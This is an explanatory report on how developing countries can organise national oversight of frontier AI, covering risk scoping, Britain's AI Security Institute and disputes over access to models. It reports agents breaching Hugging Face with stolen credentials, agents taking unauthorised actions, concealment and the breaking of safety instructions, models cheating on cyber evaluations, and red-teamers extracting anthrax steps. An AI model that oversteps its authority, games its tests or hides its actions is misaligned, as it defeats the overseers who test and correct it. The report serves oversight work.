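# Organising National Oversight of Frontier AI in Developing Countries

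## What frontier AI oversight means for a country that does not build the models

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents that developers build on them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as drafting a letter, writing software or explaining a laboratory procedure, while most older AI systems did only one job. An agent is a general-purpose model with tools (a web browser, a memory, control of a computer) that let it pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Oversight means finding out what risks a model poses and acting on the findings, with or without legal powers over the developer.

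The frontier has no fixed technical threshold. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* records that the governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 described frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Under that definition, a model leaves the frontier when better ones appear, even though it is no less dangerous than before.

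Very few countries build such models. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by over 100 experts. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025, puts the United States' share of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers at 75% and China's at 15%. Companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading models. Nearly everyone else lives in an importing country, where people use frontier models but nobody builds them, and where the developers are out of the law's reach. That includes many rich states. It also includes almost every developing country, in the sense of the International Monetary Fund's group of emerging market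 and developing economies, with China as the large exception. (Many writers on the subject say "Global South" instead.)

### How a model reaches a country

A model is one part of an AI system. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Some safeguards, such as filters that block harmful requests, are in the surrounding software, so the same model can behave differently depending on how it reaches users.

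The most visible way a frontier model reaches a country's residents is through an app or website on their phones. Local firms can also use an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to a developer's model and receive the answers. A bank's customer-service chatbot may work this way without its customers knowing. Cloud companies also offer models alongside the storage and computing that ministries and banks already rent from them. In all of these cases the model stays on someone else's computers, usually abroad. By contrast, anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model (the "weights", the numbers set by training) and run or change the model without the developer.

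| Route | What the government can see | What it can influence |
|---|---|---|
| App or website | How the finished product behaves, from an ordinary account; residents' complaints | Its own officials' use; the provider's duties to residents, so far as it can enforce them abroad |
| API | The local firm and its product; the model underneath, if the firm has to name it | The local firm, through licences, sector rules and public contracts |
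| Cloud service | The customer's contract, settings and usage records | The terms on which ministries and regulated firms buy |
| Downloaded weights | The model itself, as deeply as staff and computers allow, but not who else is running it | Known users at home; nothing about copies already in circulation |

Here, a government can mainly influence people and firms inside the country. The table includes neither training nor the developer's internal tests. Bengio and colleagues note that even policymakers in the countries that build the models know little about how developers make, safeguard and test the most advanced ones, and know least about models that a company so far uses only internally.

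Engineers in a poor state can examine an open-weight model far more thoroughly than one they can reach only through an app, and they need no one's permission. But nobody can recall the model after release, its safeguards are easier to remove, and misuse happens without a developer monitoring it. Closed and open models are also less distinct than they appear in the table. In distillation, a developer trains a cheaper "student" model on the outputs of a stronger one, and Bengio and colleagues warn that this can spread advanced capabilities even from closed models. Keeping a model closed may therefore only delay the free release of a similar one.

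### Oversight, regulation, testing and deciding

Regulation consists of binding rules and someone with the power to enforce them, but oversight can do without either. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) contrasts the European Union's AI Office, which can use legal powers under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, with Britain's AI security institute, which has no regulatory powers. The British institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Many such bodies are called "AI safety institutes", and most of them cannot order a developer to do anything.

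A state without those powers can still warn its banks, speed up the patching of vulnerable hospital software, or refuse to let a ministry connect an AI agent to the tax register. An importing country can take these steps because they apply to institutions it already governs.

Testing and deciding are also separate jobs, and a small body that confuses them will waste money. Suppose a test finds that a model can break into nine of twenty practice networks. Whether the central bank should delay a new AI assistant still depends on matters outside the test, such as the age of the bank's software and what the country loses by waiting. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from INESIA, the French evaluation institute, that evaluators with few resources should first settle which decision the work will inform, for whom, and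 which results would change the next step. By that reasoning, a test is not worth running if the ministry would do the same thing whatever the result.

Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing of a model's capabilities and safeguards before its release. Developers report their own tests in a system card, which also describes the model's capabilities and safeguards. AI assurance, a broader term, means using tests, audits or certification to assess whether an AI system deserves trust and to communicate the result. Reliance means that a state uses another authority's assessment as evidence but still makes the decision itself and remains responsible for it. Light-touch review is a short examination of a model by or for the state that requires no licence and is usually voluntary and time-limited.

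The difference between a model and a system matters in practice here. In another contribution that UK AISI describes, Singapore's institute discusses how to test whole systems in realistic conditions. An importing country can do some of this testing itself. Its banks' chatbots, for example, run on local data and answer in local languages, and foreign institutes are unlikely to have examined them.

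### Security risks and the wider harms

The security risks discussed here are cyberattack, biological and chemical misuse, and agents that act outside the authority people have given them. AI also causes many other harms, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* covers seven domains, including the economy, human rights and child safety. The 2026 edition of the review by Bengio and colleagues is narrower than the first edition, published a year earlier. It drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the edge of what the models can do, but keeps labour markets and human autonomy.

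Digital Watch reports that critics of the safety institutes object that a narrow focus on safety pushes aside misuse, economic disruption and inequality. The objection has force in a developing country, where job losses or deepfake abuse may well hurt more people than a laboratory accident ever will. The case for treating frontier safety separately is practical. The wider harms depend heavily on how people use a system, and data protection, labour and consumer authorities already deal with much of that. Judging whether a model can write a working attack on a power company's software requires testing the model, and few governments employ anyone who can. The two areas still overlap, since fraud with a cloned voice is a crime, a consumer problem and arguably a security problem.

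Evidence for the security risks is uneven and is strongest for cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and they find that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. The launch announcement for the International AI Safety Report (2026) mentions underground marketplaces that sell ready-made AI attack tools to people with little skill. In an interview with Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), the report's chair pointed to attacks in late 2025 in which a group allegedly sponsored by the Chinese state used the coding tool Claude Code. It is still unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more from such tools.

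The evidence on biological and chemical weapons is weaker. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice. The tests did not show that they would, and Bengio and colleagues say it remains hard to judge how much the difficulty of getting materials still holds people back.

Assessments of the risk that AI agents escape control changed between February and September 2026. The February review concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for "loss of control", which it defined as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. In September the UN panel issued a brief on a real incident. Its announcement, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), uses a looser definition: humans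 cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The apparent change is therefore partly a difference in definition. The two documents are also not fully independent, since Bengio chairs the first group and co-chairs the second. But the incident was new, and the February review could not have considered it because it drew only on evidence published before December 2025.

Any yearly review of AI capabilities will be out of date before the next one is due. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, a measurement ten months old understates the current length by a factor of roughly three to six.

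### From Bletchley to 2026

Government testing of frontier models is only about three years old. Before the Bletchley summit of November 2023, Mohanty and Bharadwaj write, companies normally briefed officials on the risks. At the summit, the participating companies committed themselves to independent testing of their latest models. Britain and the United States launched institutes that month, and Japan, Canada, Singapore, South Korea and the EU later set up their own. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to form an international network. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The new name omits the word "safety". In 2026 the network completed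 its first guidance on good testing practice. It now has ten members, by UK AISI's list, and Kenya is the only developing country among them.

Until recently, an importing country got the same models as everyone else and could try them out on the day of release, but that is no longer always true. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI observed in July 2026 that leading developers had begun to restrict models that exceed the companies' own risk thresholds. In April, Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and offered it to selected organisations for defensive work. An opinion article on that episode, Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South’s AI Governance Dilemma*, distinguishes states that can evaluate a capability before it spreads from those that can only react afterwards.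 The article gives little weight to the fact that restriction also keeps a model from most criminals, which benefits a country with weak defences as much as anyone. But such a country has no way to use the time before similar capabilities spread, because it does not know which flaws the model found.

The second change came in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, the agents used stolen or compromised credentials and ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a model that OpenAI had not yet released. Nobody outside the company could have bought or tested the unreleased model.

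A frontier model can harm a country without entering it by any of the four routes. Bengio and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10% of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Low use does not protect a country from an agent that breaks into a server, because the agent needs no local users. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that a local failure could spread across national boundaries, though it does not predict severe loss of control.

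The panel gives two interpretations of the incident, and a country that imports the models should care which is right. The first is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. A developer can fix that, and a foreign government can reasonably ask for proof. The second is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. If so, a clean test result from last spring may provide little assurance, whoever ran the test.

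### Risk at home, tests abroad

The central difficulty for an importing country is that it bears risk from systems whose main safety tests took place elsewhere. Most countries depend on systems they "cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local context", according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Developers carry out many of the safety assessments themselves (UN News, 2026). Safety tools often rely on limited test data that companies choose to disclose, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*.

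Countries often depend on other people's tests, and many fly aircraft that they could never certify from scratch. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, names aviation and medicine in the panel's announcement as fields that learned to manage high-risk systems through incident reporting and independent scrutiny. But an aviation authority that certifies an aircraft can also ground it, and works to a published standard. Most frontier AI testing is still voluntary, and the tests are less reliable. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which results before release do not reliably predict what a system does in real use, and they report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Performance also tends to fall in languages other than English. A government in Addis Ababa or Dhaka that reads a system card is therefore looking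 at evidence about conditions somewhat different from its own, from a developer with an interest in the result.

The UN panel says that many advanced economies also lack the expertise to assess frontier models. A developing country has less money and fewer specialists to make up for this, and usually less influence when it asks an AI developer for information.

The worked examples use an illustrative country, an invented lower-middle-income state of 50 million people, to show what the government of such a country can do. The illustrative country has a central bank, a data protection authority and a national computer emergency response team (CERT), which receives reports of cyber incidents and coordinates the response. It has no frontier developer, and no one in its government is yet responsible for finding out what a new model can do.

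## Deciding whether a national body is worthwhile and which risks it should cover

The illustrative country's government should ask whether overseeing frontier AI is worthwhile before making anyone responsible for it. A minister could reasonably decide to read the foreign institutes' warnings and spend the money on better-protected servers instead.

### What a national body could add

A state keeps its authority over its own banks and ministries even if governments weaken an international agreement or a developer changes its safeguards without asking any importing country. People who favour national oversight therefore often call it a last line of defence. This is an argument for having officials who can act on a warning, but a much weaker argument for testing models.

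The need for local evidence is a better reason to do some testing, since problems in languages other than English may go unnoticed abroad. Such testing can take a lot of work. According to *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, Dias's brief for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Indian evaluators adapting a common bias test had to correct its questions by hand, translate them into seven languages, have people check the translations and devise new measures before their first experiment. Testing whether a model refuses to help a fraudster in Bengali would need much the same preparation.

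A country with its own findings can also contribute when governments and companies set testing standards. Dias lists weak representation in international forums among the obstacles developing countries face. This benefit will probably come last, because delegates need evidence before they can contribute much.

One argument against a national body is that an importing country lacks leverage. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, describe systems that have their documentation in one jurisdiction, were trained in a second and are used on people living in a third. Each company involved can truthfully say that the duty to explain belongs to someone else. Much of the national body's testing would also repeat published work. Britain's institute reports how well new models hack, and a country that repeated those tests would learn roughly what it could have read for free.

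Developing countries also have more urgent needs. In the survey behind INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026), 94% of law enforcement agencies reported insufficient digital forensics tools, and many countries' cybercrime units have fewer than ten staff. Where police cannot examine a seized phone, the money for an AI laboratory would be better spent on forensics. Announcing a body is also much easier than running one. iAfrica, summarising an analysis by Karen Allen for the Institute for Security Studies, reports that South Africa promised a state cybersecurity coordination centre a decade ago and still does not have it.

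A national body may not help at all when the government is the threat. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) describes Chinese officials using Anthropic's Claude models to judge how politically sensitive people's posts were and to pick possible targets. iAfrica mentions a surveillance operation in Mali that profiled opposition figures. An oversight office that answers to the ministers behind such a project is unlikely to stop it, and the office's specialists might end up working on it.

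Together, these objections rule out a national testing laboratory in most importing countries. They are weaker against a small team, perhaps two or three people with a specified duty, who read foreign evidence, know which domestic systems are exposed and can get a bank or ministry to act. A shared African institute, as some have proposed, would spread the cost of anything larger. If officials cannot name a decision that the small team would change, the money should go to the CERT.

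### Harms that are already happening

A government that sees a use for such a function still has to choose which risks it should cover. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the institutions built to govern AI's future "have no tools for AI's present". By their account, the new safety institutes watch frontier models for dangerous capabilities but have no mandate to examine the systems that already score, sort and advise people in the Global South.

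Galdon Clavell and Magaard base their argument on the shortage of published evidence about deployed systems. They found fewer than twenty independent audits and assessments published in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Other researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone.

An audit of a model used by a Latin American government shows how a high headline score can hide missed cases. The model ranked children by risk, drawing on 280 variables and a dataset of 3.9 million children. It predicted whether a child would enter a protection programme that involved separation from the family, which happened to roughly 3 in every 1,000 children. Its headline score was 0.94, meaning it had a 94% chance of ranking a randomly chosen child who was separated above a randomly chosen child who was not. But the system raised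 alerts only for the top 5% of risk scores, and those alerts caught 73% of the separated children.

If those rates held for all 3.9 million children, the model would raise about 195,000 alerts, of which about 8,500 would be correct, and it would miss about 3,200 children. A caseworker who had heard only the "94 percent" figure would not know this. The model also scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, although its developers had left that age group out of the training data. The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it.

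The case is persuasive about that system, but the wider argument has weaknesses. The 234 algorithms are all Latin American, while the audits come from several continents and include tests of commercial face-recognition services, so the two numbers don't form a valid ratio. The number of audits also depends on what counts as one. A Chilean university laboratory has assessed more than a dozen public-sector models since 2021, but published case summaries instead of full reports. Galdon Clavell and Magaard are professional auditors who rely mostly on their own audits, as they acknowledge.

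The claim that there are "no tools" is also too strong, because Singapore has worked on testing whole systems. Galdon Clavell and Magaard's own organisation has found a weakness that testers of frontier agents look for. When it assessed a farming-advice platform used in Kenya and India, it found no structured defence against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model will read.

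The shortage of audits for systems such as child-welfare models is a reason to make someone responsible for auditing, but it does not reduce frontier risks such as attacks on banks. Rich countries have other layers of scrutiny beneath the safety institute, while in much of the Global South, Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue, the institute's layer is the only one. A developing country that copies the British institute's remit may therefore copy the gap in it without having the institutions that partly fill that gap in Britain. Galdon Clavell and Magaard would start with development banks and foundations, which could make independent evaluation a condition of their funding. A finance ministry can ask for such a condition without a new law.

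### How exposed a developing country is to frontier AI

The case for including frontier risks rests mainly on cyberattacks, which have become cheap to attempt. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin for the Bank for International Settlements, estimates that a full chain of attack steps uses about 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. At mid-2026 prices, that costs $5,000 to $10,000 on Claude Mythos Preview, about a fifth as much on other leading models, and as little as $50 to $100 on cheaper ones such as DeepSeek. These prices are for one attempt, whether or not it succeeds, and a cheap model may fail far more often.

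They add that attackers may gain more than defenders even if both adopt the tools at the same pace, because a defender has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. By one measure, restricting the strongest model, Mythos, helped only briefly. It passed 68.6% of the expert-level hacking tasks set by Britain's institute, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released weeks later, passed 71.4%.

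Other figures in the bulletin are harder to interpret. The number of newly catalogued critical software flaws rose from about 10 a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026. Aldasoro and colleagues caution that such counts also grow with the software industry and with the number of people looking for flaws. Finding flaws also helps defenders, and monthly security fixes to the Firefox browser jumped sixfold after the Mythos announcement. But fixes protect only those who install them. INTERPOL found that the weaknesses most often targeted in African networks were publicly documented, such as those in outdated routers and VPNs. Faster discovery could leave organisations that patch slowly more exposed.

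Small lenders are one group that might fall behind. FinDev Gateway's *FinDev Guide to Mythos*, written for people who work on financial services for the poor, describes a July 2024 ransomware attack on one technology provider in India. The attack disrupted payments at nearly 300 small institutions, and their customers could not withdraw cash. It came almost two years before Mythos, and FinDev Gateway does not attribute it to AI, but it shows how many institutions can depend on one supplier. FinDev Gateway worries that a model able to automate a whole attack could hit more institutions at once. It also doubts whether the protections that large American firms are developing with early access to Mythos will reach microfinance lenders and mobile money operators.

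The most direct case comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A group whose methods Anthropic considers consistent with Russian state espionage broke into a North African government technology authority. It stole credentials to a VPN appliance, which staff use to connect remotely, and used them to take over the authority's central account server. It then copied more than 300,000 national identity records and commercial registry data on over half a million companies.

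Anthropic reports that the group used AI at every stage of its operations, and that its agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it. But the company does not separate what the AI did in this intrusion from what people did, does not name the country, and is describing misuse of its own product. Two details still matter for deciding which risks to cover. The misuse involved Anthropic's ordinary Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so keeping Mythos from the public would not have prevented it. The attackers got in with a stolen login, and a ministry with poorly protected remote access would have suffered the same loss even if it had studied the most dangerous model in the world.

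The best-known African statistic on the subject deserves more caution. INTERPOL surveyed 49 African member countries and received 36 replies. Asked how often cybercrime cases in 2025 involved AI, 47% of respondents answered "occasionally" and 8% "frequently". INTERPOL added these shares of respondents together and reported that 55% of cybercrime cases involved AI. INTERPOL (2026) repeated the error in its August press release, which described AI as "enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes", and iAfrica repeated the claim.

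The answers, though, are about how often respondents see AI. Seventeen and three countries out of 36 would round to 47% and 8%, so the figure is very probably the share of countries that encounter AI at least occasionally. That could include a country where AI turns up in one case in fifty. INTERPOL checked the survey against data from security companies, but those data also have gaps. South Africa accounted for 92% of the ransomware one company detected in Africa, which may partly reflect where its customers are. A government that budgets as if most of its cybercrime depended on AI could neglect the SIM-card fraud that drains mobile wallets. In the same survey, 97% of countries reported mobile money fraud.

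According to News Ghana, Bright Simons, vice president of the think tank IMANI Africa, worries that the public misread Mythos in a different way, as proof that AI had suddenly become "super-smart". In his view, its gains in reasoning were fairly modest, and its real strength was combining many human-made tools over long tasks. He compares this to handing an energetic child a games console that controls missiles and satellites.

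Simons may separate intelligence from the ability to plan long tasks too sharply, since most people consider such planning part of intelligence and the hacking tests measure both together. His distinction is still useful to a government that imports its models, because although it cannot make a foreign model less intelligent, it can decide which registers, payment systems and passwords AI agents operating in the country can access.

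### A procedure for choosing the risks

Dias recommends that developing countries start with a national AI risk assessment, because their risks differ. Fraud by criminal groups is a leading concern in Southeast Asia, while Pacific island states worry about AI's environmental effects. A small team can complete a first round of the assessment in a few weeks, following four steps.

1. **List the risks as events.** "AI and cyber" is too vague to rate. "An attacker uses an AI agent to stop payments at several lenders" is specific enough for a bank supervisor to discuss.
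2. **Rate the exposure.** Ask who would suffer at home and how badly, and how easily the event could happen. Record the strength of the evidence separately, because a single score would hide the difference between a severe risk with thin evidence and a moderate one that occurs every month.
3. **Ask who already acts.** Count an agency only if it has both the duty and the staff, and can point to something it did recently.
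4. **Ask what a national body would add.** The answer should name a decision and the person who would take it. If the answer is only "awareness", leave the risk out.

In a hypothetical country, 31 of the 40 small lenders rent their software from the same company, and those 31 together serve six million people. The tax agency is about to let an AI agent amend taxpayers' records. Two public laboratories store dangerous pathogens, and an election is due next year.

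| Risk (invented case) | Exposure | Evidence | Who already acts | What a body would add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on banks and lenders | High | Good | Central bank, for large banks; CERT, after an incident | A map of shared suppliers; early advice on what to patch |
| Biological misuse | Severe but uncertain | Thin | Health ministry | A contact for foreign warnings |
| Election manipulation | High next year | Fair | Electoral commission | Technical help when the commission asks |
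| Failure of a government-run agent | Rising | Fair | Nobody; the data protection authority covers part of it | Review before an agent gets access |

The national body should cover the attack on banks, mostly because of the small lenders. At the BIS bulletin's lowest prices, someone could make one attempt on each of the 40 for $2,000 to $4,000 in total. Many of those attempts would fail. But lenders that were once too small to justify a week of a skilled criminal's work are now worth attacking, because an attempt takes only an afternoon of machine time. A single success against the shared supplier would cut off 12% of the population. The central bank supervises the large banks closely but has never inspected that supplier. A national body could prompt the governor to order an inspection of the supplier and a test of its backups before the end of the quarter.

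Biological misuse is the hardest of the four risks to decide on. An outbreak could kill more people than the other three combined, but the evidence for the risk is weak, and the country has nobody who could safely test a model for it. Domestic tests would add nothing to the foreign results and might create hazards. The sensible choice is to keep the risk on a watch list and name one health ministry official to receive warnings from abroad. A credible warning would trigger a security check at the two laboratories.

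Election manipulation is a real risk. iAfrica describes a domestic campaign in Kenya that used Claude to write batches of 50 tweets made to look like spontaneous comment, including a false claim that the opposition was breaking apart. The illustrative country should still let its electoral commission lead on this risk, because the people with most to gain from such a campaign may be in government, and an office under a minister should not decide which political speech is fake.

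A national body can help on request, such as by passing evidence about suspicious accounts to a developer. It should probably advise the commission against spending much on software that claims to detect AI-written text. iAfrica reports that operators in the Central African Republic used Claude to remove the formatting that makes such text recognisable.

Of the four, the tax agency's agent has had the least attention, and a national body would add the most there. An attacker might hijack the agent, or the agent might misread a rule and change thousands of records in a night. The data protection authority can ask whether the agency handles personal data lawfully, but nobody asks what else the agent can do. Simons's point about tools applies here, so the agency's director could let the agent read records and propose changes, and give it power to amend them only after a review. The two sides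 of the scope dispute come closest on this case, because the agent runs on a frontier model and is also a deployed public system of the kind that Galdon Clavell and Magaard say nobody examines.

The initial scope therefore covers two risks. One more goes on a watch list, and another stays with a different institution. Other countries will get different answers from the same steps. A state with a large biotechnology industry would rate the second risk higher, and a state with no plans for government agents could postpone the fourth. Almost any country could immediately act on Allen's modest first recommendation, a basic policy on how staff use AI. Such a policy is needed because officials who paste sensitive files into a public chatbot expose them in a way that no foreign institute will find.

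### Signs of a wrong scope

A government is likely to get the body's scope partly wrong at first. To find the errors, staff should record whether each serious incident fell within the scope and which decision, if any, each piece of work changed.

Suppose instead that the illustrative country copied a foreign institute's list of risks and left out systems already in use. After a year, the body has published four papers on loss of control. The CERT has handled 48 serious incidents, 30 of which began with a stolen password, and the body has no record of any of them. The tax agent has wrongly fined 9,000 people, who complained to a newspaper because no office would take the case. Nobody can name a bank or ministry that changed anything because of the body's work. The body's scope is too narrow or covers the wrong events.

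If the body's scope is too wide, its staff may spend their time on work that belongs to other agencies and miss important changes in frontier models. Suppose the same staff cover deepfakes, job losses and biased credit scoring, and they receive 300 complaints. They forward most of these to the data protection authority, which would have received them anyway. Meanwhile, a developer releases a model with much stronger hacking skills, and the staff do not read its system card for six weeks. A high share of forwarded cases is a fairly reliable sign that the scope is too wide, because it means other agencies were already responsible for them.

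The third symptom is an exposure column that still reads "unknown" for the same risk at two reviews in a row. The staff have probably either never asked the agency concerned or been refused an answer, which is easy to miss because the entry looks like caution. The body should either get the information or drop the risk and tell the minister that nobody is covering it.

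## What existing oversight bodies do and which parts transfer

The illustrative country's small team has so far been given two things to oversee, the supplier that the lenders share and the tax agency's agent. It need not invent its own methods, because several foreign bodies have been testing frontier models since 2023 and some of them give their tools away. But those bodies have advantages that most importing countries lack. For example, a developer may respond to a request from the British government but not to one from Zambia's. Before copying any part of the foreign bodies' work, the government should find out what makes that part possible.

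### How Britain's AI Security Institute works

Britain's institute gets access to models by agreement with their developers. *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* (Kore and Dhawan) traces the institute to a government taskforce of April 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, persuaded OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to promise access to their models before release, but the promise has no legal backing. In February 2025 the government changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security". Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. The institute's remit excludes bias and freedom of speech.

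The AI Security Institute's staff cannot test everything. In the first year they chose models likely to match or beat the best existing ones at general tasks, according to the institute's account of its early work.

It is less clear how far inside a model the testers can see. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes deep system access that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American testers in 2025, and the AI Security Institute claims "privileged access to their development approaches". Yet a New York Times report of May 2026, carried by The Indian Express, states that the institute's researchers receive no information about how developers train the top models. Both accounts could be true if the companies explain their safeguards but not their training. This matters to anyone who relies on British results, because the UN panel thinks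 some training methods may teach agents to conceal what they are doing, and testers who see only the finished model could miss it.

Once a model arrives, the staff can test it in several ways. Automated question sets measure what it can do, and "uplift" studies measure how much more people can achieve with its help. In agent tests, the staff give the model tools and a goal. They can also red-team it, which means attacking its safeguards to make it do something its developer has forbidden.

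The New York Times reporter watched four members of the red team try to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. It refused when they asked directly. They then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step method. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The testers pass such results to the developer, which tries to fix the problem and reports back.

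By December 2025 the AI Security Institute had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested, a result that alone would not help a ministry choose between two products. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* also includes a more useful comparison. For certain kinds of malicious request, the expert effort needed to break the safeguards of two models released six months apart differed 40-fold. A safeguard that takes a specialist days to break will stop most ordinary fraudsters.

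The institute tests hacking skills on cyber ranges, which are practice networks that can be attacked safely. An agent must complete a long series of steps in the right order, as a real intruder would. One simulated attack on a company network has 32 steps and would take a skilled human about 20 hours. In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulations, according to the AI Security Institute's publications list.

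Scores such as "nine of twenty networks" can be too low or too high. In mid-2026 the institute showed that agents do better when testers let them use more computing power and, according to MLex, warned that cheaper evaluations could lead policymakers to underestimate a model. Three weeks later the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which inflates scores if testers don't detect it. A government that lacks both the money for long runs and the staff to read an agent's logs would have both problems.

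In July 2026, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were found to perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The finding matters particularly to countries that do not build models, because it makes a British test of a closed model a rough forecast of what anyone will be able to download half a year later. If the test shows that a new model can break into a common type of server, a CERT in an importing country has about half a year to get those servers patched.

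### Tools, secrets and the use of findings

The AI Security Institute gives away much of its software. Inspect, which it released in 2024, sends tasks to a model, lets the model use tools, and scores the answers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes already use it. In June 2026 the institute added an Engineering Playbook that describes the five layers of its testing platform and links to the code where it is public. The institute suggests that other organisations could use the playbook for "building their own AISI", but they would have to get the models and staff elsewhere.

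The links to the security services are harder to see from outside. Adam Beaumont, interim director until 2026, came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre on how defenders can use AI. Government testers can use classified information about real threats when deciding what to test, which private laboratories usually cannot do. The disadvantage for everyone else is that the institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Findings also go to "international counterparts", according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, but a country with no agreement with Britain should assume it sees only the published part.

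The clearest example of a finding that reached people who could use it comes from April 2026. The institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it published its results six days after Anthropic announced the model. On 15 April ministers cited the testing in *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (Jarvis, 2026), which warned British business leaders that AI models were becoming able to do hacking work that had required rare expertise. The letter was sent less than two weeks after the model was announced, though whether businesses then patched their systems is a separate question. Other governments can use the published British results to write similar letters to their own banks.

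The institute's wider record is good, though much of the evidence comes from the government that runs it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models went on sale, but their source is the annual report of its parent department. Better evidence is that developers keep submitting models to a team that finds flaws in them, which suggests they learn something from the testing.

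### What goodwill cannot secure

The same arrangement leaves the institute unable to make a company strengthen a safeguard, delay a release or submit to a second test, as Wählisch (2026) points out in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*. He adds that testers who criticise a developer too forcefully may lose access to its next model. The company can mention the government's testing in its report without disclosing what the testers found or whether they thought the fixes were adequate.

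The institute has published unfavourable findings despite its fear of losing access. On 28 September 2026 it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that the target depends on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. It also disclosed its own failure that July, when agents it was testing took unauthorised action on the live internet. But outsiders cannot know which criticisms it made only in private.

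Wählisch also complains that no formal route leads from a finding to an action. The April letter worked because ministers chose to write it, but no rule obliged anyone to tell the banks. Germany decided in June 2026 to create its own institute, and he wants it to settle in advance which authority can demand a correction and when to tell the public. A small country can settle this more easily than Germany because it has fewer people to contact.

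Access turned out to need a second party's consent. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had twice declined to submit a model within a month. One of the models it withheld was Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes that decision to the White House request, while Business Standard reports that Anthropic gave no explanation.

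The US reversed course in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, according to LBC. Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) also covered the reversal, but both accounts rely on the Telegraph. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. That is exactly the time between the first press reports of the request and of its withdrawal, so the real interruption may have been longer.

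Britain recovered its access because it is a close US ally, it had a minister who could press the case, and the developers value its institute's work. An importing country with the same promise from the same companies would have far less to bargain with if the US government objected.

A parliamentary committee has also had difficulty meeting the institute. In a letter of 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained that his committee had asked in July to meet the institute, had waited almost two months for a reply, and had then been offered a date when its members would be away. The delay may have been a scheduling problem, but a body that keeps many of its findings confidential has more reason than most to meet legislators when they ask.

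### The European AI Office and the power to compel

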